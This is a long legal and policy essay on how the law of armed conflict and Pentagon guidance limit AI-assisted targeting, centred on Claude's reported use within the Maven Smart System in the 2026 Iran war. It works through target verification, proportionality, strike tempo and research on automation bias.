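# Legal limits on the Pentagon's use of AI to pick targets, after Claude's role in the Iran war

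## What Claude did in the Iran war and what the Pentagon says about the law

Claude is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, built by the American company Anthropic. The US military used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that US commands use to combine intelligence, manage targets and plan strikes. People familiar with the operations told several news organisations that Claude helped to flag places to bomb. The Pentagon has disclosed very little about how it used Claude, but it has repeatedly said that its use of AI follows the law.

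In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (May 2026), the CNN reporter Sean Lyngaas asked what that law forbids. Lyngaas answered that commanders are accountable for lethal decisions and their consequences, but that the law otherwise sets no explicit limit on where the military may use AI in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

The law of armed conflict, the body of international rules on how war is fought, still obliges commanders to keep civilian casualties as low as feasible whatever technology they use. Its rules bind people who rely on software even if they don't mention software. But lawyers have to work out most of the limits on AI from rules that weren't written with it in mind.

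### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon's fullest statement of its position came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at a Senate budget hearing on 30 April 2026. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked him whether there would always be a "human in the loop" when AI contributes to lethal targeting. The transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) shows that she struggled to get a plain yes. Hegseth first attacked Anthropic, whose contract terms the Pentagon had rejected, and then said, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." When Rosen asked him to confirm that this would always be so, he replied that it was part of the department's terms of service and "how we operate". Rosen then cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, offered a "yes" on Hegseth's behalf, but Hegseth himself said, "The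 answer is we follow the law, absolutely." He said that AI "is not making lethal decisions" only after Rosen objected that human control mattered more than following the law.

Hegseth was making two separate claims, one about law and one about practice. If a law required a human decision before each strike, the claim about practice would follow from the claim about law, and Hegseth could have named that law. He did not name one in the exchange.

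Other officials have made stronger statements about the practice. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said in a March video quoted by DefenseScoop that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". President Donald Trump told *Time* magazine in April, according to Good Morning America (2026), that a human would always make lethal decisions: "I wouldn't allow AI to do it." These are assurances about how the current leadership intends to act, and a later commander or president could withdraw them without breaking any rule that either man mentioned.

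In a more lawyerly written statement, a Pentagon official told CNN's Lyngaas that "the human operator and the chain of command" must answer for whether the military uses an AI tool lawfully, and that the software bears no responsibility. The statement is clear enough about blame, but it doesn't specify what the operator has to check before a strike, how long the check should take, or which tasks the Pentagon would refuse to give to a model.

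### What the reporting attributes to Claude

The first account, The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), reported that the military attacked Iran with Claude's help. Separately, it cited sources who said that Central Command uses Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios. Central Command declined to comment on specific systems in the operation. Later retellings combined the two claims. Parmy Olson's column *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), for example, said that Claude was used for all three tasks in the strikes.

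The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* cites two people familiar with the system, who said that "Maven, powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets during planning for the attack, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. One person added that the AI tools also evaluate a strike once it is under way. According to the *Post*, the military had used the combined system to propose targets, track logistics and summarise incoming intelligence, but never before in a major war.

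CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources confirming that the military used Claude in the opening attack and kept using it after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop. The order allowed six months for a phase-out. A Pentagon memo of 6 March, reported in WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*, likewise gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS on the record that the department uses Claude to synthesise documents and to make logistics and supply chains more efficient, "among other tasks". He did not say whether those tasks include picking targets.

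Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) differs from the *Post*'s account and treats Claude as an add-on to Maven, which could fuse data and assess bomb damage before any language model existed. Citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, the article says that Claude does not itself recommend targets, but helps coordinate Maven's other modules and AI models and serves as a sophisticated interface for the user.

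These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The *Post*'s sources were describing Maven and Claude together, and a later *Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Claude powers the US version of Maven only "in part". Suppose a planner asks for all the air-defence radars in a province, Claude passes the request to the modules that hold the detections and target records, and Claude then returns a ranked list. The planner could fairly say that Claude suggested targets, while an engineer could fairly say that it fetched and arranged what other components produced. Public reporting does not establish how much of the selecting and ranking happened in the language model.

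That gap matters legally because different uses of a model can lead to different faults. A model that summarises an intelligence file could leave out that a building has changed hands, while one that ranks a list of targets could push a doubtful site to the top. These faults call for different checks, and an investigator would look for them in different places. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) noted in the first week of the war that the details of Claude's use were not public, and inferred from earlier deployments that analysts probably reached it through Palantir's software. Later reports gave more detail about the system as a whole, but none links a specific Claude output to any target struck, including the school in Minab that a US missile destroyed on the first day.

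In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that a second model, xAI's Grok, was already in use within Maven, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an Agence France-Presse report. The government submitted the declaration when it intervened in a lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP had brought against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. Stanley added that Maven had "enabled" US forces to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Air Force Times reported that he listed targeting among Grok's uses there, along with intelligence, readiness and recruitment, but did not explain how operators used it in combat.

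The declaration's sentence about 2,000 targets credits Maven, which used Grok in some unspecified way. The government also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, because it was arguing that a court should not cut the power to xAI's data centre. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) nevertheless takes the sentence to mean that Grok contributed to the workflows behind those strikes, which seems the natural reading. Because at least two companies' models fed Maven, nobody can infer Claude's part in the war from what Maven did.

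### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Google supplied early algorithms and withdrew because its employees protested, but the algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to Lawfare. Meanwhile, Palantir had built a prototype that displayed Maven's detections alongside other data, and this grew into the Maven Smart System. Just Security, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the system was used in targeting as early as 2019, if not before, in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. In tests, early versions correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and their accuracy in snow was 30 per cent.

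The best public description of the current version of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven connects to language models through a Palantir software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would use that layer to bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on such networks. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS estimates about 80,000 by May 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a "program of record", meaning one with a lasting place in the budget.

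Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a road in southern Iran. Maven combines the footage with satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents; Central Command's version already drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in pictures, puts a yellow box around the launcher on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. This step needs no language model, but one can be used immediately afterwards. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's geospatial intelligence agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of such detections. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions.

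The next step is target nomination, in which a particular person, object or place is proposed for attack. In a demonstration that Stanley gave in March, the user picks out a detection and moves it into a workflow for military leaders to consider. A planned campaign starts from stored records instead. Defense One, again following Joshi, reports that a commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate uses satellite imagery, intercepts and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. The reporting ties Claude more firmly to nomination than to any other step. Michael Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have the combined system produce target lists by category (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance.

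A specialist called a weaponeer then matches targets with available munitions, and Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike, comparing their distance, fuel and time to target. Batir told Manson that language models can also help develop courses of action at this stage. A military lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the proposed strike. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, says the Pentagon is reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. If that is right, the Pentagon is using AI in the step that is supposed to catch errors in the others, but the evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for the reports about target lists.

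Then a commander approves the strike, and staff turn the decision into orders for the units that will carry it out. The Pentagon's assurances are about this approval step, and none of these accounts has a language model taking the commander's place. But before the commander considers the launcher, a model may have summarised the intelligence, ranked the launcher above other targets and suggested how to attack it. The commander therefore decides using information that software has partly selected. After the strike, the sequence starts again. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

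### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Everything in that sequence belongs to what specialists call a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information, including targets, for a person who then decides. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. An example is a drone that a soldier launches towards an area and that then finds and attacks a vehicle on its own. Maven with Claude, as the reporting describes it, is decision support because a person still has to order each attack.

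This distinction matters because both public argument about military AI and many of the rules have concentrated on autonomous weapons. A tool that proposes hundreds of targets to a human can fall outside rules written for machines that fire by themselves. The passage of Directive 3000.09 that Rosen cited covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems". Anthropic wanted two restrictions in its contract, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance of Americans, so the Soufan Center concluded that Claude's use in Iran did not necessarily breach either.

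The distinction also makes the Pentagon's replies less reassuring. When CNN asked for the latest legal guidance on using AI in war, the official cited the directive on autonomy in weapons and said that a human operator had always been in the loop. A decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition, whether an officer spends an hour on each target or approves a whole page of them at a glance.

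The difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon is smaller than the definitions suggest. Tamara Rozouvan (2026) spoke with Palantir representatives in May 2026 for the defence publication *Janes*. Her article, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of the software behind Maven can be automated so that a person approves a target and the system makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. This is still decision support because a person approves the target. Without that step, the same software would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

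Limits on such a tool could come from the law of armed conflict, the Pentagon's own directives, or the military lawyers and civilian-harm staff who advise commanders. They could also come from liability after an unlawful strike, the terms on which a company sells its model, or acts of Congress.

The law of armed conflict binds American forces in the same way whether or not the United States could lawfully go to war with Iran. The legality of going to war is a separate question that depends on the UN Charter and, under US law, on the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution.

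## What the law of armed conflict requires before a suggested target is struck

### Which rules bind the United States

The fullest written version of the targeting rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not one of its 174 member states, but much of the Protocol still binds American forces as customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider themselves legally obliged to. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) and the duty to take precautions in Article 57 as customary law. The United States has objected to other parts, notably the rules for people and buildings of doubtful status.

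The Pentagon sets out its own reading of the law of armed conflict in its Law of War Manual, first published in 2015. The department calls the manual "authoritative legal guidance" for its personnel in an announcement that Just Security published as *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal service, cautions in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published by West Point's Lieber Institute for the study of the law of war, that other parts of the US government do not necessarily share the manual's views. The Pentagon can amend the manual without asking Congress, as it did twice in 2016 and again in July 2023, but it can't change customary law by itself.

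The July 2023 edition of the manual appears to be current, since the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revision in 2025 or 2026. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a National Guard artillery officer and law student, still relied on that edition's new sections in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), which applies the manual to Maven and two other systems.

Section 5.4.2 of the manual tells combatants to attack only military objectives, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, to take feasible precautions, and to assess the information they have in good faith. The section is addressed to people, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, understands the law the same way. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)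 says that the humans using a system must comply with the law, and that the system itself has no such duty. A nomination from Maven therefore has no legal standing of its own and is one piece of information that a person must assess in good faith.

### Distinction

Article 51 of the Protocol forbids attacks on civilians, and Article 52 forbids them on civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An air-defence radar station qualifies by its nature. A hotel can qualify by its use if officers run operations from it, and it can lose that status when they leave. "Purpose" means how the enemy intends to use an object later.

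Software can help more with the first part of the test than with the second. Maven can show that a building resembles a depot and that military lorries have visited it. Whether destroying the building would bring a definite advantage today depends on what the enemy could do without it and on the commander's aims. The answer may change within a week even though the database entry stays the same.

Even the first part is hard when an object is military only because of how the enemy uses it. In its discussion of autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) warns that such cases depend on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that do not fit generalised target profiles well. The warning also seems to apply to software that nominates targets by pattern, although a person using it still has a chance to notice what the pattern missed. A person's status can change even faster than a building's, because civilians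 lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Lawyers disagree about whether a strike based on an honest mistake is lawful. Just Security describes distinction as an objective obligation, meaning the target must actually be a military objective. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful satisfies the rule. Suppose a model labels a student dormitory as a barracks, and an officer makes every reasonable check and still misses the error. The attacking state has violated the law on the stricter reading, even if nobody deserves punishment, but has complied on the American reading because the officer reasonably believed the label.

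### What to do when the status of a target is in doubt

If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a home, school or other normally civilian object for military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Article 50(1) likewise requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. A 1985 memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that presuming people to be civilians would protect guerrillas posing as civilians.

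The 2023 edition reversed this. Section 5.4.3.2 now says decision-makers "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in another post in the Lieber Institute's series *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, note that a footnote qualifies the presumption. They also argue, in a passage Boothby quotes, that the new text seems to tell soldiers to see their whole environment as civilian. That would make the manual stricter than the Protocol, whose presumptions apply only once doubt exists. Britain applies the Protocol's presumptions only when the doubt is substantial.

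The manual does not specify how much information overcomes the presumption. Brian Cox, who used to advise commanders on targets, complained in the same Lieber Institute series that military lawyers must now tell a commander to presume civilian status without being able to say what degree of certainty would rebut it. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, likewise thought the changes significant but confusing to implement. Boothby is less concerned, agreeing with the legal scholar Michael Schmitt that no single level of certainty could fit every attack and that the attacker has to be confident enough for the circumstances.

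The manual rejects any fixed standard of evidence or proof, so a machine's confidence score of, say, 90 per cent cannot settle whether a commander may strike the target it nominates. Some doubt does not rule out an attack if the commander acts in good faith and takes feasible steps to verify the target. The commander may not attack on mere speculation, however, and Boothby reads this rule as covering some "signature strikes", which are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern but whose identity the attacker does not know. Relying on software that nominates people by pattern can come close to speculation if nobody adds other information to what the software found.

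### Feasible precautions

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military.

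Section 5.5.3 of the manual, also new in 2023, gives examples of ways to verify a target. Staff can review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information, check the location against no-strike lists, and gather more information, for instance by sending a drone. They can recheck targets a commander has approved, at reasonable intervals and when new information arrives. During the attack, they can confirm that the object in view is the intended target. Not every strike has to include all these steps. A planner working on next week's strikes usually has time for most of them, but soldiers under fire may not have time for any.

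The first item applies directly to a nomination from Maven. To review the reliability of the information, someone has to find out what the nomination is based on, and it is not enough that the system produced it. Verification also has to continue after approval. Writing about autonomous weapons, Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by AWS* that the duty attaches to the actual person or object under attack and lasts until someone or something has identified it. If that is right, an officer who confirms a list of coordinates in the morning has not finished verifying the buildings that missiles will hit that evening.

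Boothby disagrees with the manual about whether the law requires measures to reduce cognitive bias. Section 5.4.3.3 of the manual describes such measures, including training and red-teaming (having colleagues attack a plan's assumptions), as precautions that the law does not require. Boothby argues that if a force knows that a bias leads to misidentified targets, and knows that training reduces the bias, then the training is a feasible precaution and the law requires it. His argument matters for AI because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is well known. If he is right, the Pentagon could not drop the training as a matter of policy, as the manual's view would allow.

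Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The manual's advice to re-check approved targets serves the same purpose. It is less clear what counts as "apparent" when the information is in software, since Maven might hold a new image of children in a courtyard that no analyst has opened. It would be odd if an attacker could escape the duty by not looking at its own data, and the commentators offer some support for a stricter reading. Boothby thinks that decision-makers must consider all relevant information that is reasonably available, and Ezekannagha infers from good faith a duty to consider information that is accessible and usable. Neither says how much of a database staff must search before each strike.

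### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The manual's wording is nearly identical. The test is what was expected beforehand, so the actual death toll does not decide whether the attack was lawful. There is no fixed ratio, so a high expected toll may be lawful if the target is very important, and a single expected death may be excessive if the target hardly matters.

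The ICRC notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and that their commanders treat the result as one source among others. But lives and military advantage have no common unit, so if a system reduces the comparison between them to a number or a green light, someone has already decided how many lives a given advantage is worth, perhaps months earlier and for a different campaign. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects to converting contextual judgments into numerical thresholds in this way, and Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, traces the practice to the Vietnam War. Ezekannagha, who is otherwise optimistic about Maven, sees the largest legal risk in a commander accepting a recommendation as if it had already settled proportionality.

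Proportionality is also a poor safeguard against mistakes about the target. If the database wrongly lists a building as an unoccupied military store, the casualty estimate will be close to zero and the strike will pass easily. Just Security points out that such a calculation satisfies the rule on its face but rests on false premises. Staff have to catch the error earlier, when they verify the target, which is one reason Dorsey insists that attackers exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment.

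### When it is reasonable to rely on the software

The legal test for all these decisions is what a reasonable commander would have done, acting in good faith on the information available at the time. The commander must honestly believe that the target is lawful, and that belief must be objectively reasonable. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Facts that emerged only after the strike do not count against the commander.

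Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, applied the standard to AI in his interview with Lyngaas. He said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and by extension on any AI system and its output. A commander can fail this test by trusting a tool too much. Ezekannagha suggests that a commander who neglects a tool the military bought to reduce uncertainty may also fail to assess the available information in good faith. She leaves open whether the law ever requires anyone to use such a tool, but thinks commanders who use one without learning how it works fall short.

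The manual's general standard takes into account the time and resources available, the risk to civilians and to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. It does not specify when to trust an AI output, but a reasonable commander would want more checking when a mistake would endanger more civilians.

A known error rate helps only if it was measured in conditions like the present ones, as early Maven's trouble with snow showed. It also means little unless the commander knows how common real targets are. In an invented city with 1,000 warehouses, 20 hold weapons. A tool that finds 90 per cent of the weapons stores and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other warehouses will flag 18 weapons stores and 49 other warehouses, so about 27 per cent of its flags are right. If human intelligence first narrows the search to 40 warehouses that include all 20 weapons stores, the same tool will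 flag 18 weapons stores and one other warehouse, so about 95 per cent of its flags are right. A commander told only that the tool is "90 per cent accurate" can't tell which situation applies.

Tests may not supply a usable error rate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail. The ICRC says enemies change their behaviour once fighting starts, which makes older training data less representative.

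The age and origin of the data matter as much as the model does. Just Security argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires target data to be at least reasonably current, particularly for a fixed site that the attacker can observe. Origin is harder to see after a language model has summarised the file. Three reports that repeat one old database entry can look like three confirmations, and a commander who sees only the summary cannot tell that they share a source. The ICRC therefore recommends interfaces that show how recent the data are and how much weight the system gave them.

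How much it is reasonable to rely on an output also depends on whether anyone can check it against something else. If the system draws a box around a missile launcher in a photograph, an analyst can easily check it by looking at the photograph. A claim that a building is a command post is much harder to check when the system inferred it from thousands of phone records, so it is reasonable to rely on it less unless a separate source supports it.

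Under section 5.10.4 of the manual, the precautions a commander can take depend partly on the time available. Ezekannagha contrasts artillery crews returning fire, who may have to act on incomplete information, with staff using Maven for deliberate targeting, who have more time and resources, so "the law correspondingly expects more" of them. Human Rights Watch goes further, arguing that an attacker that shortens its own decision time by adopting a fast AI-enabled method should not be allowed to cite lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

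### An invented case: the warehouse beside the clinic

Suppose Maven nominates a warehouse in a southern Iranian port city as a target, on the grounds that it stores missile parts. A clinic stands 40 metres away. The nomination rests on a 2022 database entry, an intercepted call that mentions "the parts", and satellite images from last month that show army lorries at the loading dock. Claude has condensed all this into one paragraph for the commander.

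Warehouses normally serve civilian purposes, so the commander starts by presuming that this one is civilian. Software can count the lorries, look up the owner and find every other mention of the address, but a person has to judge whether the results point to missile parts or to something harmless, such as army lorries delivering flood relief. Under the second part of the test, if the parts left a fortnight ago, destroying the empty building may bring no definite advantage unless the commander has grounds to believe that Iran will use it again.

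The images are a month old and the commander has time, so another look is feasible. A drone films crates that match known missile packaging, which largely settles how the site is being used. Maven checks the location against the no-strike list within seconds, but the list does not include the clinic, which opened last spring. An officer finds the clinic on an ordinary online map, which software could also have searched if someone had connected it.

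Once the target is confirmed, staff consider how to attack it. The weaponeering software calculates that a large bomb at midday would bring down the clinic's near wall. A smaller bomb dropped on the far end of the warehouse at night, when the clinic is closed, would probably break only the clinic's windows. Waiting until night gives Iran ten more hours to move the crates. Article 57 also calls for an advance warning when an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one, and a warning here would probably lead Iran to empty the warehouse. The software can set out these options, but the commander has to decide which are practicable.

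For the night strike, the software estimates that two civilians would die, a watchman and a passer-by. If the crates contain guidance units for missiles that could hit ships that week, a reasonable commander might well find the advantage large enough. If they contain spare parts for a missile that Iran has retired, two deaths look excessive. A database can help identify the parts and a military lawyer can advise on how the rule applies, but the commander must still judge whether the harm would be excessive.

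An hour before launch, the drone feed shows people carrying stretchers from the clinic into the warehouse. The building is still a military objective because the missile parts are still there, but the estimate of two deaths no longer holds. The commander has to suspend the strike while staff reassess the harm, and cancel it if the new figure is excessive. An automatic alert would help if it reached someone with the authority to stop the launch.

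### Whether the existing rules are enough

Both sides of this dispute accept that existing law covers AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) calls the current rules "technology neutral", and in its submission to the UN the ICRC grants that decision-support systems can reduce civilian harm, for example by detecting civilians or recognising protective emblems. The two sides disagree about whether general duties are specific enough to control such systems.

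Ezekannagha thinks Maven does not change what the law requires, and that using it can itself be a feasible precaution because it lets a staff take more care in the same amount of time. She wants units to check the system's databases on a schedule, name the people responsible for updates, and keep every fire command editable by a human. She presents these measures as ways to comply with existing law. Schmitt and Watts also start from existing law. They are leading work on the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which is meant to explain how that law applies. An advantage of a flexible standard is that when software makes a check easy enough to be feasible, the law begins to require it without a new treaty.

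The ICRC ends its submission with 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems. It says commanders must not use an output as the sole basis for a legal assessment and should cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. Forces should restrict each system to tasks for which they have rigorously tested and legally reviewed it, and should suspend it when problems appear. The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to give people time to think. Some of these recommendations restate what Article 57 arguably requires already, while others are closer to good practice. The ICRC demands a new binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but for decision support it mentions new legal instruments only "where necessary".

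Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states guarantee meaningful human control, reliable data, and systems whose outputs people can explain and trace. One of its main reasons is that an officer who cannot see why a system produced an output may be applying the law to wrong information without being able to tell. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, similarly argues that these tools shape a decision before a human is involved, and that law and policy have not kept up.

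The strongest argument for specific limits is probably the one about self-imposed haste. If feasibility depends on the time available, an attacker that controls the time partly controls the legal standard it must meet. Human Rights Watch presents its answer as how the law should be interpreted, and cites no court that has ruled that way. The Pentagon's release on the 2023 manual instead affirmed that the law lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. Ezekannagha finds no minimum standard of precaution in the law beyond feasibility.

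Specific limits would also be easier to check. An inspector can establish whether a unit consulted a second source or used a model outside the conditions in which it passed its tests. Establishing whether a commander's confidence was reasonable is far harder, especially when the file is secret. But specific limits would remove some flexibility, and a compulsory pause could give a missile crew time to fire. A moratorium might also remove software that would have found the clinic, although Human Rights Watch's wording concerns AI as the basis for an attack and might allow a tool that only looks for reasons not to strike.

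The ICRC's recommendations do not bind the Pentagon. An American commander who strikes based on Maven's output alone breaks the law only if checking a second source was feasible or relying on the output was unreasonable.

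## Whether human review still works at a thousand targets a day

Whether staff could feasibly have checked a target depends partly on how many others they had to check that day. Hegseth and Cooper both promised a human decision, but neither said how long one takes. The published strike counts give a rough idea of the time available, though they don't all measure the same thing.

### What the strike figures count

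American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Israel struck more than 750 others, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Just Security puts the American figure at ten times the number of targets the military could process before it had Maven.

The United States did not keep up that pace. Its military counted a little over 2,000 targets after four days, according to *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, so the second, third and fourth days averaged somewhat more than 300 each. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reported a total of 5,500 after 11 days. CSIS found that the pace then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026) cites a later CSIS estimate of 273 a day for the last two weeks before the April ceasefire.

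On 6 April, Central Command announced a total of more than 13,000 targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, dates that figure to the one-month mark. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, gives 38 days in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), which fits the date of the announcement. The average over 38 days is about 340 targets a day.

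Targets, strikes and bombs are different counts, because several strikes can hit one target and one strike can involve several bombs. Israel's final statistics, reported by The Jerusalem Post (2026), list 18,000 bombs in about 10,800 attacks on around 4,000 targets, which had some 6,700 components in total. One Israeli target might be an entire base. Adding those 4,000 to the American 13,000 gives about 17,000 targets in roughly 40 days, but the two militaries counted differently. Israel also seems to have used more than one method. CSIS attributed to Israel more than half of the 15,000 targets that the Pentagon reported for both countries after two weeks. That is inconsistent with 4,000 Israeli targets in the whole war, unless the earlier count was of something closer to individual attacks.

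In the best-known statement about pace, General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at Central Command, said in April that the command had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours" and had capacity for more, Lyngaas reported. In military usage, dynamic targets are those that come up during an operation rather than those listed beforehand. If Kurilla used the word that way, he was describing something much harder than what US forces did on 28 February, when they worked from what CSIS calls a long-standing target list.

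Other campaigns have also started at a high pace. Israel said it hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets in Lebanon on one day in September 2024, and its daily figure fell to 280 later that week, according to Airwars. The pace in Iran was still extraordinary by American standards. In Yemen in 2025, US forces took 52 days to hit about as many targets as they hit in Iran on the first day.

### Minutes per target

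If ten review teams worked around the clock on 1,000 targets a day, they would have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes for each target. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, they would have about 42 minutes for each. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 personally would have 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours. The ten teams are hypothetical, because the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or how it divided the work.

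Mistakes can be estimated the same way. If 1 per cent of approved targets are wrong, which is another invented figure, a day with 1,000 targets produces ten wrong ones and a campaign of 13,000 produces 130. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who has written a book on military lawyers, as telling Fortune that AI multiplies error "by orders of magnitude". Jones gave no measurement, and the arithmetic supports a weaker claim. Ten times as many targets means ten times as many mistakes if the error rate stays the same. If the software cut the error rate to a tenth, the number of mistakes would not rise.

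Most importantly, the 14.4-minute figure leaves out work done before the war. Analysts may have spent days on a missile base that had been on Central Command's list for years, so the figure probably understates the total scrutiny that most of the first day's targets received. But even a careful review from several years ago can't show what a building is used for now. The figure is more realistic for the re-check, which has to fit into the last days before a strike. News reports attribute the Minab strike partly to outdated intelligence.

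Review faced a different difficulty later in the campaign. CSIS thinks the military added targets more slowly once it had used up the original list, because staff had to identify each new target, validate it and prepare an attack package. They had more time for each target, but had to do all of that work within it. By July, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor, Cooper was telling the Pentagon and the White House that the list was mostly exhausted. A shortage of targets is a problem for review because it gives staff a reason to accept weaker ones.

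The sum also treats all targets alike, though a radar station on an empty headland needs little discussion and an office block in Tehran may need a day. A team can review forty buildings on one base together. Several specialists usually review each target in turn, so one that gets 14 minutes from the commander's staff may already have had hours from an intelligence analyst.

### How well people check a machine's recommendation

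More time helps only if people use it to check the computer's advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

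Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If trained officers behave similarly, a short introduction to Maven could make them trust it more than they should. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and neither experiment tested officers who review real targets with colleagues and a lawyer.

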